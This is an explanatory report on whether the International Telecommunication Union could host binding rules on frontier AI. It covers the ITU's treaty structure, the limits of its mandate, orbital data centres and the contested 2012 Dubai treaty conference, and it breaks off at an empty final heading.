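# The International Telecommunication Union as a Host for Binding AI Rules

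## What is the ITU, and which of its rules bind states?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations specialised agency for telecommunications, based in Geneva. Its best-known job is sharing out the radio spectrum so that one country's broadcasts, phones and satellites do not interfere with another's. It also publishes technical standards for networks and helps poorer countries build them. Its treaties bind nearly every government, which is true of few of the bodies now discussing artificial intelligence. That makes the ITU a possible host for binding rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training and deploying them. Whether it would be a good host depends first on what its treaties require and of whom.

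Governments founded the ITU in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, according to LegaCarta's *Constitution and Convention of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU)*. According to TechAfrica News (2024), radio got its own treaty on 3 November 1906, when 30 states signed the first radiotelegraph convention in Berlin, agreed rules on maritime communication and safety, and made SOS the international distress signal.

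The ITU's current founding treaties are its Constitution and its Convention. States signed both in Geneva in December 1992, and the two treaties replaced a 1982 convention when they took effect on 1 July 1994. The Constitution sets out the ITU's purposes and organs, while the Convention covers procedural details, such as who may attend a conference and how arbitration works. According to ITU's *Collection of the basic texts of the International Telecommunication Union* (2023), states amended them at five conferences between 1994 and 2010 and made no changes in 2014, 2018 or 2022.

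### Members, organs and conferences

The ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 members from industry and academia (ITU, 2026). Each state has one vote. A company usually joins as a Sector Member, which requires that its government approve or at least not object. Sector Members can chair study groups and help adopt technical standards, but they may only observe at the conferences that write treaties. An AI developer that wanted a say in treaty negotiations would do better to get its staff into a national delegation, since each government picks its own delegates and may include company employees.

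The member states meet every four years in the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's supreme organ and the only one that can amend its Constitution and Convention. The conference also sets the strategic plan and spending limits and elects the Secretary-General, a post Doreen Bogdan-Martin has held since January 2023. The latest conference met in Doha in November 2026. It drew 179 member states and more than 3,000 delegates, according to *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026).

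Between those conferences, a Council of 48 states runs the organisation. This is the maximum size, because the Convention caps the Council at a quarter of the membership. The Council meets every year, approves the budget and supervises the administration. It can act only within the powers that the Plenipotentiary Conference has delegated to it, which do not include amending treaties.

The daily work falls to three sectors:

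- The Radiocommunication Sector deals with spectrum and satellite orbits. Every three to four years it holds a World Radiocommunication Conference (WRC), which revises the treaty on radio. The next is due at the end of 2027, with Shanghai as the proposed venue. The sector also has a Radio Regulations Board of twelve elected part-time experts, who approve the procedures for applying that treaty and consider interference cases.
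- The Standardization Sector studies technical, operating and tariff questions and issues standards, which the ITU calls Recommendations. An assembly meets every four years to set up its study groups and approve their programme.
- The Development Sector gives technical assistance. Its conferences cannot make treaty law at all, because the Constitution bars them from producing Final Acts, the texts that delegations sign at the end of a treaty conference.

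The World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT), which is outside the sectors, is the only body that can revise the treaty on cross-border telecommunication services. It has no regular schedule and meets only when the Plenipotentiary Conference decides to hold one. The last took place in Dubai in 2012.

### The order of the texts

Article 4 of the ITU Constitution lists three legal instruments: the Constitution itself, the Convention and the Administrative Regulations. The Administrative Regulations are two treaties, the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), which "regulate the use of telecommunications and shall be binding on all Member States". Resolutions and Recommendations make up most of the ITU's output but are not on the list.

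| Text | Who adopts it | Does it bind states? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Plenipotentiary Conference; each state then ratifies | Yes, and it prevails over every other ITU text |
| Convention | Plenipotentiary Conference; each state then ratifies | Yes, but it gives way to the Constitution |
| Radio Regulations | World Radiocommunication Conference | Yes, subject to consent and reservations |
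| ITRs | World Conference on International Telecommunications | Yes, subject to consent and reservations |
| Resolutions | Conferences, assemblies and the Council | No; they direct the ITU's own work |
| Recommendations | Study groups and assemblies, with companies taking part | No, unless a treaty or national law makes them compulsory |

The Constitution prevails over the Administrative Regulations where they conflict, and the conferences that revise the Regulations must make decisions that conform to the Constitution. On a plain reading, then, only the Plenipotentiary Conference could expand the ITU's purposes, and a WRC or a WCIT could not do so by adding AI to the Regulations.

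The phrase "all Member States" is slightly too broad, because a government can withhold its consent from a revision of the Regulations or accept it with reservations. Two members may therefore owe each other different duties under the same treaty.

It also matters who carries the duties, and Article 6 settles that. Governments must follow the three instruments in the telecommunication offices and stations that they run themselves. They must also "take the necessary steps to impose the observance" of the rules on the operating agencies they authorise, a term that covers any company running an installation for international telecommunication or one capable of causing harmful interference. A satellite operator therefore answers to the government that licensed it, and that government answers to other governments. An AI rule built the same way would reach a developer only through national law.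 (Whether an AI developer could count as an operating agency at all is a separate problem, and not an easy one.)

### The two Administrative Regulations

The Radio Regulations are by far the larger treaty, with four volumes and more than 2,000 pages, according to TechAfrica News. They set out which radio services may use which frequency bands, and on what conditions, and how governments must record the frequencies they assign to stations. Most provisions of the current edition took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the ITU library. The preamble in *Radioreglement 1979* (2023), published on the Dutch government's law site, Overheid.nl, requires operators to set up and run all stations, whatever their purpose, so that they do not cause harmful interference to the radio services of other members that keep to the Regulations. The Constitution defines interference as harmful if it endangers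 a navigation or safety service, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts another service that follows the rules. So a government has a legal problem under a treaty if it licenses a transmitter that keeps disrupting a neighbour's air-navigation signals. Military radio is subject to separate, looser rules.

The 2012 version of the ITRs, published in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), has only fourteen articles and two appendices. They set general principles for international telecommunication services offered to the public and for the networks that carry them, and they expressly exclude the content of communications. The 2012 version took effect on 1 January 2015, according to the ITU history page, but the 1988 version still applies alongside it because not every state accepted the new one. Article 9, for example, allows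 a state to suspend international telecommunication services, wholly or in part, if it immediately notifies the Secretary-General, who must immediately tell all the other members. The state must send a second notice when service returns to normal.

Few of the other ITR provisions are as firm as that. States "shall foster measures to ensure" that operators give customers free and accurate information on roaming prices. They "should endeavour to take necessary measures" on spam and "are encouraged to adopt" good practice on electronic waste. All three provisions are in a binding treaty, yet a government could do very little about spam or waste and still claim to have complied. How firmly a proposed AI clause would bind states would likewise depend largely on its verb.

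### Resolutions and Recommendations

ITU conferences adopt many resolutions, which mainly affect the ITU itself. According to ITU's *Report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2026), the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest modified 56 resolutions, adopted six new ones and started a major workstream on AI. In spring 2026, for example, the Council adopted a resolution on attacks against civilian telecommunication infrastructure in Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. In practice, this gave the ITU the task of producing a report, with a damage assessment, by November. A resolution can also urge governments to act, and they may feel some political pressure to comply, but Article 6 does not oblige them to abide by resolutions as it obliges them to abide by the treaties.

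Government and company experts develop Recommendations together in study groups. Purely technical Recommendations can pass without a formal consultation of governments, which is a large part of the process's appeal to industry. The Convention requires that consultation for any Recommendation that has policy or regulatory implications, or whose scope is in doubt. A Recommendation on when AI developers should stop training a model would surely have such implications, so governments could object to it even though it would be voluntary.

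A Recommendation can become legally binding when governments make it part of a treaty. The fourth volume of the Radio Regulations consists of technical standards that governments have chosen to incorporate this way, by reference. Under Article 1.4 of the ITRs, however, a reference to a Recommendation does not give it the legal status of the Regulations. National regulators can also make a Recommendation binding on a licence holder by writing it into the licence.

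### Binding and enforceable

A rule is binding on a state when international law requires the state to follow it. It is enforceable when someone detects a breach and the breach has consequences for the offender. Binding rules are not always enforceable, as two ordinary ITU duties show.

Some of the ITU's binding rules carry penalties, and others do not. Each state chooses its level of contribution but must then pay it in advance each year. The ITU's accounts show who has not paid, and a state loses its vote once its arrears reach the amount due for the two preceding years. States are equally bound to give notice when they suspend international service. If a government cuts its links without giving notice, outsiders may well see that traffic has stopped, but Article 9 of the ITRs sets no penalty. Under the Constitution, states lose their votes for unpaid dues and for failure to ratify, not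 for breaking the Regulations. Another government can choose to complain, negotiate or go to arbitration.

A rule can also be enforced without being legally binding. Nobody has to follow a Recommendation, but a manufacturer that ignores the standard its customers' networks use may be unable to sell its equipment. A treaty is therefore not always the strongest instrument available, and the ITU's ability to make binding rules is a weaker argument for giving it responsibility for AI rules than it first seems.

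Enforcement is more complicated when a rule applies to companies. If a developer breaks an AI rule, its own government has to find out and act, and if it doesn't, other governments have to find out about that failure. A rule can be fully enforceable within one country but nearly worthless between countries, or the reverse.

How much this matters depends on what the rule demands. Four sample duties cover a good part of the range:

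1. Registering large training runs. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and a developer or its government would enter every run above an agreed size in an international register.
2. Reporting serious incidents. A government would have to tell the others, within a fixed time, when a frontier model had caused or nearly caused grave harm.
3. Admitting outside evaluators. A developer would have to let independent testers examine its models and safety measures.
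4. Halting a training run or deployment above an agreed danger threshold.

States could make any of the four binding by agreeing to the right treaty text, but the problems of enforcement would differ. A refusal to admit evaluators would be obvious immediately but hard to penalize. An unregistered training run or a concealed incident may never be discovered. A halt is probably the hardest to enforce, because somebody must first measure the model against the threshold, and the developer and its government then give up a great deal by obeying. The ITU has some relevant practices, since it keeps an international register of radio frequencies and its members must already notify one another when they suspend services. However, its Constitution gives nobody the right to enter and inspect a company's premises.

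## Does the ITU's mandate reach frontier AI?

The ITU Constitution does not mention artificial intelligence or computing. It ties all of the organisation's purposes to telecommunication, so the legal question is how much of AI counts as telecommunication.

The annex to the ITU Constitution defines telecommunication as "any transmission, emission or reception" of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature", over wires, radio, optical links or any other electromagnetic system. "Intelligence" here is an old word for information, not a reference to AI. The French text, which prevails when the language versions differ, uses *renseignements*. The 2012 International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), the ITU's treaty on cross-border services, repeat the definition. It is very broad about the medium and the content, but it requires someone to send or receive something,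 so computation alone does not qualify.

The ITU's purposes, listed in Article 1 of its Constitution, include improving telecommunications "of all kinds", helping developing countries build them and making networks efficient. To these ends the ITU allocates radio frequencies, promotes common standards and may "make regulations" on telecommunication matters. Its most loosely worded purpose is to promote a "broader approach" to telecommunication issues in the global information economy and society. Supporters of a wide mandate can cite that phrase, but it covers only telecommunication issues, and the ITU is to pursue it by cooperating with other organisations. Another provision concerns the safety of life through the cooperation of telecommunication services, which fits distress calls much better than AI safety. The Plenipotentiary Conference may also take up other questions as necessary, but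 only if they concern telecommunications.

Under Article 1 of the 2012 ITU text, the ITRs also "do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications". According to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*, this wording helped break a deadlock over the articles on network security and spam. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research group, noted that some people discussing the treaty ignored the sentence while others worried about how to interpret it. A model's answers to users are surely content in the ordinary sense, so a rule on permissible answers would contradict Article 1. A rule on the size of training runs would not, but it has the worse problem of hardly being about telecommunications at all. The exclusion applies only to the 2012 version of the ITRs.

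### Powers given and powers implied

A government needs no grant of power from other governments to legislate on AI or any other subject, but an international organisation has only the powers its members gave it. Lawyers call this the principle of speciality. The central authority is *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, refused to answer a question from the World Health Organization (WHO).

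In May 1993, the WHO's assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. A UN agency may request an advisory opinion only on a legal question that arises within the scope of its own activities. The judges agreed that the WHO was authorized to ask for opinions and that the question was a legal one, but found that it did not arise within the scope of the WHO's activities. They read the WHO's constitution as allowing it to deal with the weapons' effects on health and take preventive measures to protect people. But they reasoned that those effects would be the same whether the attack was legal or illegal, so the WHO did not need a ruling on legality to do its work.

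The assembly had anticipated this by arguing that no health service could cope with a nuclear war, so the only treatment was prevention, which required clarity about the law. The judges replied that the WHO could take only those preventive steps within its functions.

On the Court's reasoning, damage to telephone networks would not by itself give the ITU authority over whatever caused the damage. Suppose a frontier model could attack networks faster than operators could repair them. As the agency for telecommunications, the ITU could coordinate defences and repairs. But it could not use the assembly's argument to claim power over models on the grounds that controlling them before release might be the only real protection.

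The counter-argument is that organisations also have implied powers, which their treaties do not list. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the United Nations could claim compensation for injuries to its staff, although the UN Charter does not mention this power. An organisation has an implied power if that power is "essential to the performance of its duties". According to *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, a paper on the WHO case, some states wanted a strict test that would allow only powers absolutely necessary for the tasks listed in the treaty.

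Even a generous test for implied powers would not give the ITU much control over frontier AI. The ITU could plausibly have an implied power to collect information about AI systems that control radio equipment, because it has to coordinate the removal of interference. But a power to halt a training run is hard to call essential, because the ITU has coordinated spectrum and issued standards for decades without one.

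The WHO opinion does not entirely rule out the ITU's case. The judges also relied on the division of labour within the UN system, which leaves the use of force and the regulation of arms to the UN itself rather than its specialised agencies. That counts against ITU rules on AI weapons. But states founded no specialised agency to deal with civilian AI, so ITU rules on it would less obviously intrude on another body's responsibilities.

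The ITU's years of work on AI could also support its case for a mandate, because the Court considers an organisation's own practice when it interprets the founding treaty. In the WHO's case, the Court found no practice on the legality of weapons, and it discounted the WHO's reports on nuclear war because they dealt with health effects. Similarly, the ITU's studies and voluntary standards on AI are evidence that members accept that kind of work, but only weak evidence that they accept binding duties on developers.

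The WHO's supporters also argued that a majority had properly adopted the request. The Court answered that following the correct voting procedure does not validate a decision that exceeds an organisation's powers. The principle is a limited safeguard, because each organ initially judges its own jurisdiction and ITU members normally settle disputes about the ITU's treaties by negotiation or arbitration. If a majority at a Plenipotentiary Conference decided that AI was a telecommunication question, a state that disagreed would be more likely to withhold its consent than to win a judgment.

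### Five test cases

AI is too broad a category for a single answer. The table gives a verdict on five activities under the present texts.

| Activity | Within the mandate? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model inside one data centre | Outside | There is no international service |
| Serving a model across borders | Arguable | The traffic is telecommunication; the model probably is not |
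| AI that runs telecom networks | Inside | The rule would concern the operation of the network |
| An AI agent that identifies itself on a network | Arguable | The identification may be a network signal or part of the message |
| A data centre in orbit | Radio use inside, computing outside | The satellite needs frequencies whatever it computes |

Read literally, the definition of telecommunication would cover training inside one data centre, because the chips pass signals to one another over wires and optical fibre. But it would also cover the inside of any computer, which can't be what the members meant. In any case, Article 6 applies only where there is an international service or a risk of harmful interference. The Constitution defines an international service as one that connects offices or stations in different countries, and a training run in one building doesn't do that.

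One exception is Article 45, under which states recognise the need to take all practicable steps to stop electrical installations "of all kinds" from disturbing radio services. If a data centre's power equipment interfered with an airport's radio, its government would have to take that seriously, whatever model was being trained there. The current treaties therefore provide no real basis for a duty to register or halt large training runs. If a developer split a run between two countries, the ITU could claim authority over the link between the sites, but not over the training.

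*Serving a model across borders* is a harder case. When someone in Kenya asks a model in the United States a question, the question and the answer are international telecommunication, and ITU rules can govern how carriers handle them. It is much less clear that the developer is an operating agency. If it buys capacity from a carrier, it is a customer, much like a bank with foreign clients. If it runs its own undersea cable, it may well count as an operating agency, but its duties would then concern the cable. None of this supports a duty to let outside evaluators test the model.

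States might try to regulate models through carriers, by agreeing that carriers must block any model that no government has registered. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the ITU's mandate covers this. It would take the form of a telecommunication rule, and the ITRs already allow states to suspend services. But its purpose would be to regulate models, and the content exclusion would apply if the decision to block depended on what a model wrote.

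*AI that runs telecom networks* falls well within the ITU's mandate. If software assigns a country's phone masts frequencies that disturb a neighbour's air-navigation signals, the rules on harmful interference apply just as they would if an engineer had chosen the frequencies. Members could agree that operators must test such systems, ensure staff can override them and report failures that affect other countries. This incident-reporting duty would cover a frontier model only where an operator had put one in charge of network equipment. The duty would fall on the operator, and the developer would be affected mainly through its contract with the operator.

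Whether the ITU's mandate covers *an AI agent that identifies itself* depends on how the agent does so. An agent is a program that acts for a user, for instance by phoning a restaurant to book a table. Under Article 47 of the Constitution, states agree to take steps against false or deceptive distress, urgency, safety or identification signals, so an agent that broadcast a fake distress call would already be covered. The article fits ordinary phone calls less well, because the identification signals it refers to are those of radio stations, and an agent is not a station. The 2012 ITRs offer a closer precedent, because they ask states to try to pass on the caller's number with international calls. A marker in the call's set-up data showing that the caller is a machine would be a similar kind of signal, whereas a spoken announcement that the caller is an AI would be content.

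### Data centres in orbit

Orbital data centres are the one place where radio law already affects AI computing. Several companies want to run AI chips on satellites, which get almost constant sunlight in some orbits. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch up to one million such satellites (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The FCC approved the system, called Starmind, on 25 November. SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026).

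SpaceX has competitors. In May, Shi and Christensen's *To ODC or not to ODC* (2026) listed nine known plans, including 88,000 satellites for the US company Starcloud, 51,600 for Blue Origin, 2,800 for a Chinese project and 81 in a reference design by Google and Planet. In June, a five-month-old startup called Orbital applied for up to 100,000 satellites with about 10 gigawatts of computing in total, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation* (2026). Many of these satellites may never be launched, and Shi and Christensen point out that SpaceX's own stock-market filing describes the technology as unproven. But Forethought, in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), judges that it would be a "fairly big deal" for AI governance if a meaningful share of new AI computing did move to space within a few years.

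The ITU does not license any of these systems. SatNews' *The Radio Regulations Treaty* (2026) explains that the ITU coordinates frequencies and orbital resources between countries, while national authorities such as the FCC issue the licences. Both this coordination and the radio conditions in the Starmind licence concern interference. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, SpaceX may use two frequency bands (18.8–19.3 GHz down to Earth and 28.6–29.1 GHz up), and only for backup and emergency control of the satellites. It must coordinate with other operators, cannot claim protection from their interference and must immediately stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference.

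Nearly all the data would travel by laser instead. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) argued that these optical links pose no interference risk. They fall into a gap in ITU law because they count as telecommunication but not as radio. The Constitution's definition of telecommunication includes optical systems, while the Radio Regulations cover only waves below 3,000 GHz, and the usual infrared lasers operate near 200,000 GHz. Even the range from 275 to 3,000 GHz is not allocated to any radio service, according to the ITU rules of procedure. The Radiocommunication Sector may study any frequency, but the frequency table ends far below laser frequencies. The Secure World Foundation's *Comments on SpaceX’s Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) warned the FCC about this limit of radio-based coordination, although the foundation, a space-sustainability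 group, was worried about physical congestion in orbit, not AI.

If its own law allowed it, a national regulator might use the remaining radio link as leverage by refusing frequencies to an orbital data centre with unregistered training runs. Under the ITU treaties, this condition would need a new legal basis because it has nothing to do with interference. The FCC's decision also suggests that the agency would be unlikely to consider which model a satellite is running. When astronomers objected that the satellites would damage their observations, the FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.

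### The broad reading and the narrow one

On a broad reading, AI falls within the ITU's mandate because people reach it over networks and because it is part of "information and communication technology". ITU resolutions often use that term, and the Constitution's call for a "broader approach" gives this reading some support. But the Constitution's list of definitions does not include the term. The argument from networks would also extend the mandate to banking, medicine and newspapers, and few governments think the ITU should regulate surgeons because they consult patients by video.

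On the narrow reading, the ITU's mandate covers the transmission of a model but not the model itself. This reading is closer to the Court's reasoning in the WHO case, but it does not fit everything the members have done. The 2012 ITRs include an article on electronic waste, which is not a matter of transmission, and one on spam, which is hard to separate from content. Members have evidently been willing to go beyond the narrow reading when the subject was close to telecommunications and the duty was mild. The case for a mandate is therefore fairly good for studies, voluntary standards and soft treaty language on AI in networks, but poor for the hard duty on developers to register or halt training that binding rules on frontier AI would need.

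Members can widen the ITU's purposes by amending its Constitution, which requires a two-thirds vote and ratification. They revised Article 1 at the 1998 Plenipotentiary Conference. The limit on the ITU's mandate is therefore political as well as legal. Members have since seemed reluctant to make changes. In 2010 they set up a group to work on a "stable" constitution, and its final report was ITU's *Report by the Chairman of the Council Working Group* (2013).

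Resolutions are an easier way to extend the mandate because they need no ratification. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports joint governance of the internet by governments, companies and technical bodies, warned in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) that members could use resolutions to expand the ITU's authority over the internet. A resolution on AI could similarly add to the ITU's work, but it would not bind developers. To bind them, members would probably have to amend Article 6 as well as Article 1, since adding AI to the ITU's purposes would not change who has duties under the treaty.

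## What happened when states tried to widen the treaty in 2012?

The closest precedent for AI rules is an attempt to bring the internet into the ITRs, the ITU's treaty on cross-border services. The World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT) met in Dubai for two weeks in December 2012 to revise the treaty. At the end, 89 states signed the new version. Another 55 were eligible but did not sign, including the United States, home to most of the large internet companies.

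### Why governments reopened the ITRs

The existing ITRs dated from a 1988 conference in Melbourne, when many national telephone companies were still state monopolies. In *First Plenary of World Conference on International Telecommunications (WCIT-12)* (2012), ITU Secretary-General Hamadoun Touré put the number of mobile subscriptions at 4.3 million in 1988 and more than six billion in 2012. Over the same period, the internet grew from a few researchers to about 2.5 billion users. African governments also complained that developing countries had taken no part in drafting the 1988 text.

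Governments filed 1,275 proposals for the Dubai conference, according to ITU. Many dealt with familiar matters such as roaming charges, but the ones that touched the internet caused the conflict. The table compares the main ones with the treaty as adopted. It describes them largely as delegates did in ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 10* (2012) and *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 12* (2012).

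| Subject | Proposal | Treaty text |
|---|---|---|
| Naming and addressing | Arab states wanted provisions on the control and misuse of names, numbers and addresses | A duty to try to prevent misuse of telephone numbers; nothing on internet names |
| Routing | Rules on the path that traffic takes between networks | No internet routing rule; operators choose routes by mutual agreement |
| Security | Russia and other former Soviet states tabled eight provisions | One paragraph |
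| Spam | Arab states wanted to define spam in the treaty | One soft article, with no definition |
| Payment | Arab and African states wanted online services to compensate the networks carrying their traffic | Nothing; a separate resolution sent related questions to a study group |

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wanted the treaty to promote commercial agreements that would give operators "reasonable compensation". It argued that operators simply sold calls to their customers in 1988, but by 2012 they sat between users and online services and carried the growing traffic of both. Such payment schemes are often called "sender pays", and this one would probably have moved money from American companies to foreign carriers. Robert Horton, who led the working group on the payment clauses, recommended deleting eight of the nine clauses because they repeated agreed text, fell outside the treaty's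 scope or belonged to national regulators. Brazil gave up the ninth to save time.

### Consensus, and the temperature of the room

Touré opened the conference by promising that it was "not about Internet governance" and that members would proceed by "consensus, in the true tradition of ITU". Four years earlier, KICTANet (2008), a Kenyan technology mailing list, had circulated remarks in which Touré explained that the ITU avoided votes on substantial issues because "voting means winners and losers". He also said that voting was the only thing that set governments apart from the ITU's corporate members. A company therefore has more influence when the ITU works by consensus than when it votes.

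It was hard to keep both promises. Touré's own list of topics for Dubai included security and spam, which several Western governments regarded as internet governance.

On the evening of 12 December the conference argued over the word "security". A small group drawn from the regions had agreed on a short paragraph about the security and robustness of networks. Poland objected that the word was too broad and that governments could interpret it differently, and Australia proposed limiting the paragraph to infrastructure. Sweden suggested that the conference at least confirm that the paragraph meant this. The chair, Mohamed Al Ghanim of the UAE, refused to open a debate on interpretation, but Touré said that the paragraph was about technical infrastructure. Germany and the United States wanted those words in the treaty, but Jordan and Mexico objected that their meaning was unclear. The UAE, which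 had withdrawn other proposals as part of the bargain, then threatened to bring them all back. The text was left unchanged, and the critics got only Touré's spoken assurance.

Later that night the conference turned to a resolution on the internet. In it, the members recognised that all governments "should have an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance", a phrase from an earlier UN summit. It also invited them to state their positions on internet policy at ITU meetings, within the ITU's mandate. The resolution was not binding, but the ITU was to print it with the treaty, so a government that signed the treaty could hardly avoid seeming to endorse the resolution.

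Al Ghanim asked for a "sense of the room", saw that a large majority was in favour and declared the resolution adopted. The next morning New Zealand asked whether there had been a vote. Al Ghanim said that there had not, that he had only taken "the temperature of the room", and that the resolution still stood. New Zealand asked for the record to show that it had voted against the resolution. The Netherlands pointed out that several delegations had opposed the text and that this was not a basis for consensus.

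The Netherlands had the stronger argument. A chair may reasonably test opinion to see whether consensus is near, but open objections mean there is no consensus yet. IFEX (2012), a network of free-expression groups, published a protest from Reporters Without Borders that Al Ghanim had declared the resolution adopted without a vote. In *Sorting out the past 36 hours at the WCIT*, Public Knowledge welcomed the clarification but warned that "dubious procedures" would help nobody.

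### Iran's motion

On the evening of 13 December, Al Ghanim presented the treaty as a package and said that delegations had agreed on more than 95 percent of it. ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications, Plenary 14* (2012), a rough live transcript, records what followed. Argentina supported the package on behalf of 16 Latin American and Caribbean countries. Iran, speaking for the Asia-Pacific group, proposed the sentence that keeps content out of the ITRs, and nobody objected. The African Group asked to add "naming, addressing and identification" to the article on telephone numbers, but withdrew the request when Canada refused.

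The draft preamble committed members to carry out the treaty in a way that respected their human rights obligations. The African Group wanted to add that member states had a right of access to international telecommunication services. According to ITU, one of its standards assemblies had just urged governments not to take discriminatory action that could impede another member's access to public internet sites. Sudan told the conference that it had great difficulty with access, and Botswana argued that a government could not provide its citizens with services it could not reach itself.

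The United States, Sweden, Britain and Switzerland replied that human rights belong to individuals, not to states. China disagreed and cited the right to development as one that states also hold. Al Ghanim tried putting the access right in its own paragraph, separate from human rights. Canada still objected, so he said he would leave the preamble as it was, as Touré had advised.

Iran raised a point of order, moving to close the debate and put the African proposal to a vote by show of hands. After Brazil asked the ITU's lawyers to explain what the vote was about, delegates approved the closure by 93 votes to none, with 16 abstentions. They then adopted the new paragraph by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions. The chair gave the required majority as 56, the smallest majority of the 110 delegations that voted yes or no. The paragraph reads: "These Regulations recognize the right of access of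 Member States to international telecommunication services."

Al Ghanim immediately declared the whole treaty adopted as amended, so the conference voted on one sentence of the preamble but never on the treaty as a whole.

The United States spoke next and announced that it could not sign. Britain said it would not sign "a bad agreement", and Canada, Denmark and the Czech Republic also rejected the text. Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Kenya and Costa Rica said they needed to consult at home.

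The statements that evening suggest that the vote was only part of the reason several Western states refused the treaty, although IFEX later published an account in which it crossed a red line for them. The United States complained about spam and internet governance and did not mention the access paragraph. Canada listed the terms for operating agencies, security, spam and internet governance. Britain did object to the access paragraph, but it had many other complaints. All three countries disliked things that were in the package before Iran spoke, so at least some of them would probably have refused anyway. The vote made refusal easier to defend, because the leadership had promised consensus.

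### Who signed

Eighty-nine states signed the Final Acts. Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT Split After Split Vote On Internet Governance Resolution* (2012) put the number entitled to sign at 144. The signatories included Russia, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and most of the African and Arab states present. Brazil, Argentina, Mexico, South Korea, Singapore, Indonesia, Turkey and South Africa also signed, so the split was less neat than the common picture of democracies against censors. Ten of the 19 countries then in the G20 signed.

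No member of the European Union signed the treaty. Japan, Australia and India did not sign either, nor did Kenya, although the African Group had proposed the disputed paragraph. Some of the absences are surprising. India had congratulated the chair on the conference's success before the vote, and Chile and Peru, which Argentina had named among the supporters of the package, also did not sign.

Touré took comfort that the signatories represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those still offline. But the countries that declined to sign still accounted for most internet traffic, according to CircleID's *WCIT-12 Disappoints* (2012).

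### The fears and the adopted text

Opponents had warned that the new ITRs would help governments censor or take control of the internet. The treaty's text offers little support for the stronger versions of this fear. Under the article on security, members must "individually and collectively endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of international networks and avoid technical harm to them. The article does not require or authorize filtering, blocking or monitoring. The article on spam uses the weaker wording "should endeavour". Access Now, a digital-rights group that had followed the talks closely, listed among the treaty's strengths that its key definitions had not been expanded to cover the internet and that it contained no language on routing.

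States already had the right to suspend international services, so a government that wanted to cut its citizens off did not need the new text. Touré had also argued at the opening that the ITRs could not override the Constitution, in which members recognise the public's right to correspond.

Still, the critics had some fair points about the drafting. Nobody had defined "security", and the chair had blocked the attempt to narrow it. An unsolicited mass email may come from an advertiser or an opposition party, and software often identifies spam by reading the text. The treaty left each government to work out how to fight spam without touching "content-related aspects". Some signatories were uneasy too. Trinidad and Tobago warned that the spam article might conflict with its own laws, and South Korea attached a declaration about how "content-related aspects" and "authorized operating agency"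 might be interpreted.

The second of those terms mattered because it determined which companies the treaty would apply to. Governments had argued over whether to cover all operating agencies or only those a state had formally recognised. They settled on agencies that a state has "authorized or recognized" to provide international services to the public. Britain thought every version on offer was inconsistent with the Constitution. A similar argument would surely arise over AI developers, which fit the old categories less well than any telephone company.

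Opponents could also worry about later revisions. Another Dubai resolution invited the Plenipotentiary Conference to consider holding a WCIT periodically, for example every eight years. If the conference had agreed, governments would have had regular chances to make mild articles stricter.

### Overreach, or a modest text refused for its symbolism?

One reading of Dubai is that governments seeking control of the internet overreached and that free countries stopped them. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* took this line at the time. It reported that the 55 countries objected to any ITU role in running the internet and that delegates had been asked to vote at the last minute on the internet resolution. (They had not: the formal vote concerned the preamble, and this confusion was common.)

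The proposals are the best evidence for this reading. Intellectual Property Watch's *WCIT* (2012) reports that the Arab states asked for treaty provisions to control naming and addressing, and that the UAE, China, Russia and others had presented the conference with a rival text about the internet. Touré's closing statement, which ITU published, described telecommunications and the internet as "inextricably linked", which was hard to reconcile with the promise at the opening. Someone who already distrusted the ITU could take that as an admission.

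On the other reading, the West rejected a modest text for what it symbolised. Richard Hill's *Overall Considerations* (2023) draws on his 2013 commentary and legislative history of the new ITRs to argue that some of the criticism was legally unjustified. His strongest evidence is that developed states accepted provisions on spam and security in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among Pacific countries, that were more specific than those in the ITRs. That is hard to reconcile with the view that a treaty must never deal with spam. These states also agreed to detailed rules on roaming in the trade agreement after opposing such rules at the ITU.

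Hill is an advocate as well as a historian, and the same submission urged governments to keep discussing the ITRs until they reached consensus. The comparison with trade deals also has another explanation, since a government can reasonably accept a rule from one body and refuse a weaker version from another. The United States helped choose its partners and the terms in a trade negotiation, but at the ITU it would have shared the interpretation of "security" with Russia, China and Iran, each with one vote.

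Hill's side has the stronger case on the adopted text, and even opponents conceded much of it. EDRi's *WCIT*, an account from a European digital-rights network, described the treaty as unlikely to make any practical difference to the internet, "at least for now". According to Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT*, critics including Ambassador Kramer, who led the US delegation, admitted a big gap between the possible and the likely consequences. The opponents were more convincing about where the ITU was heading and how the meeting was conducted. Their objection was more than symbolic, because they were refusing to accept the ITU as the place where governments make internet rules. Softer wording in the treaty could not have settled that dispute over power.

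### The price of refusing

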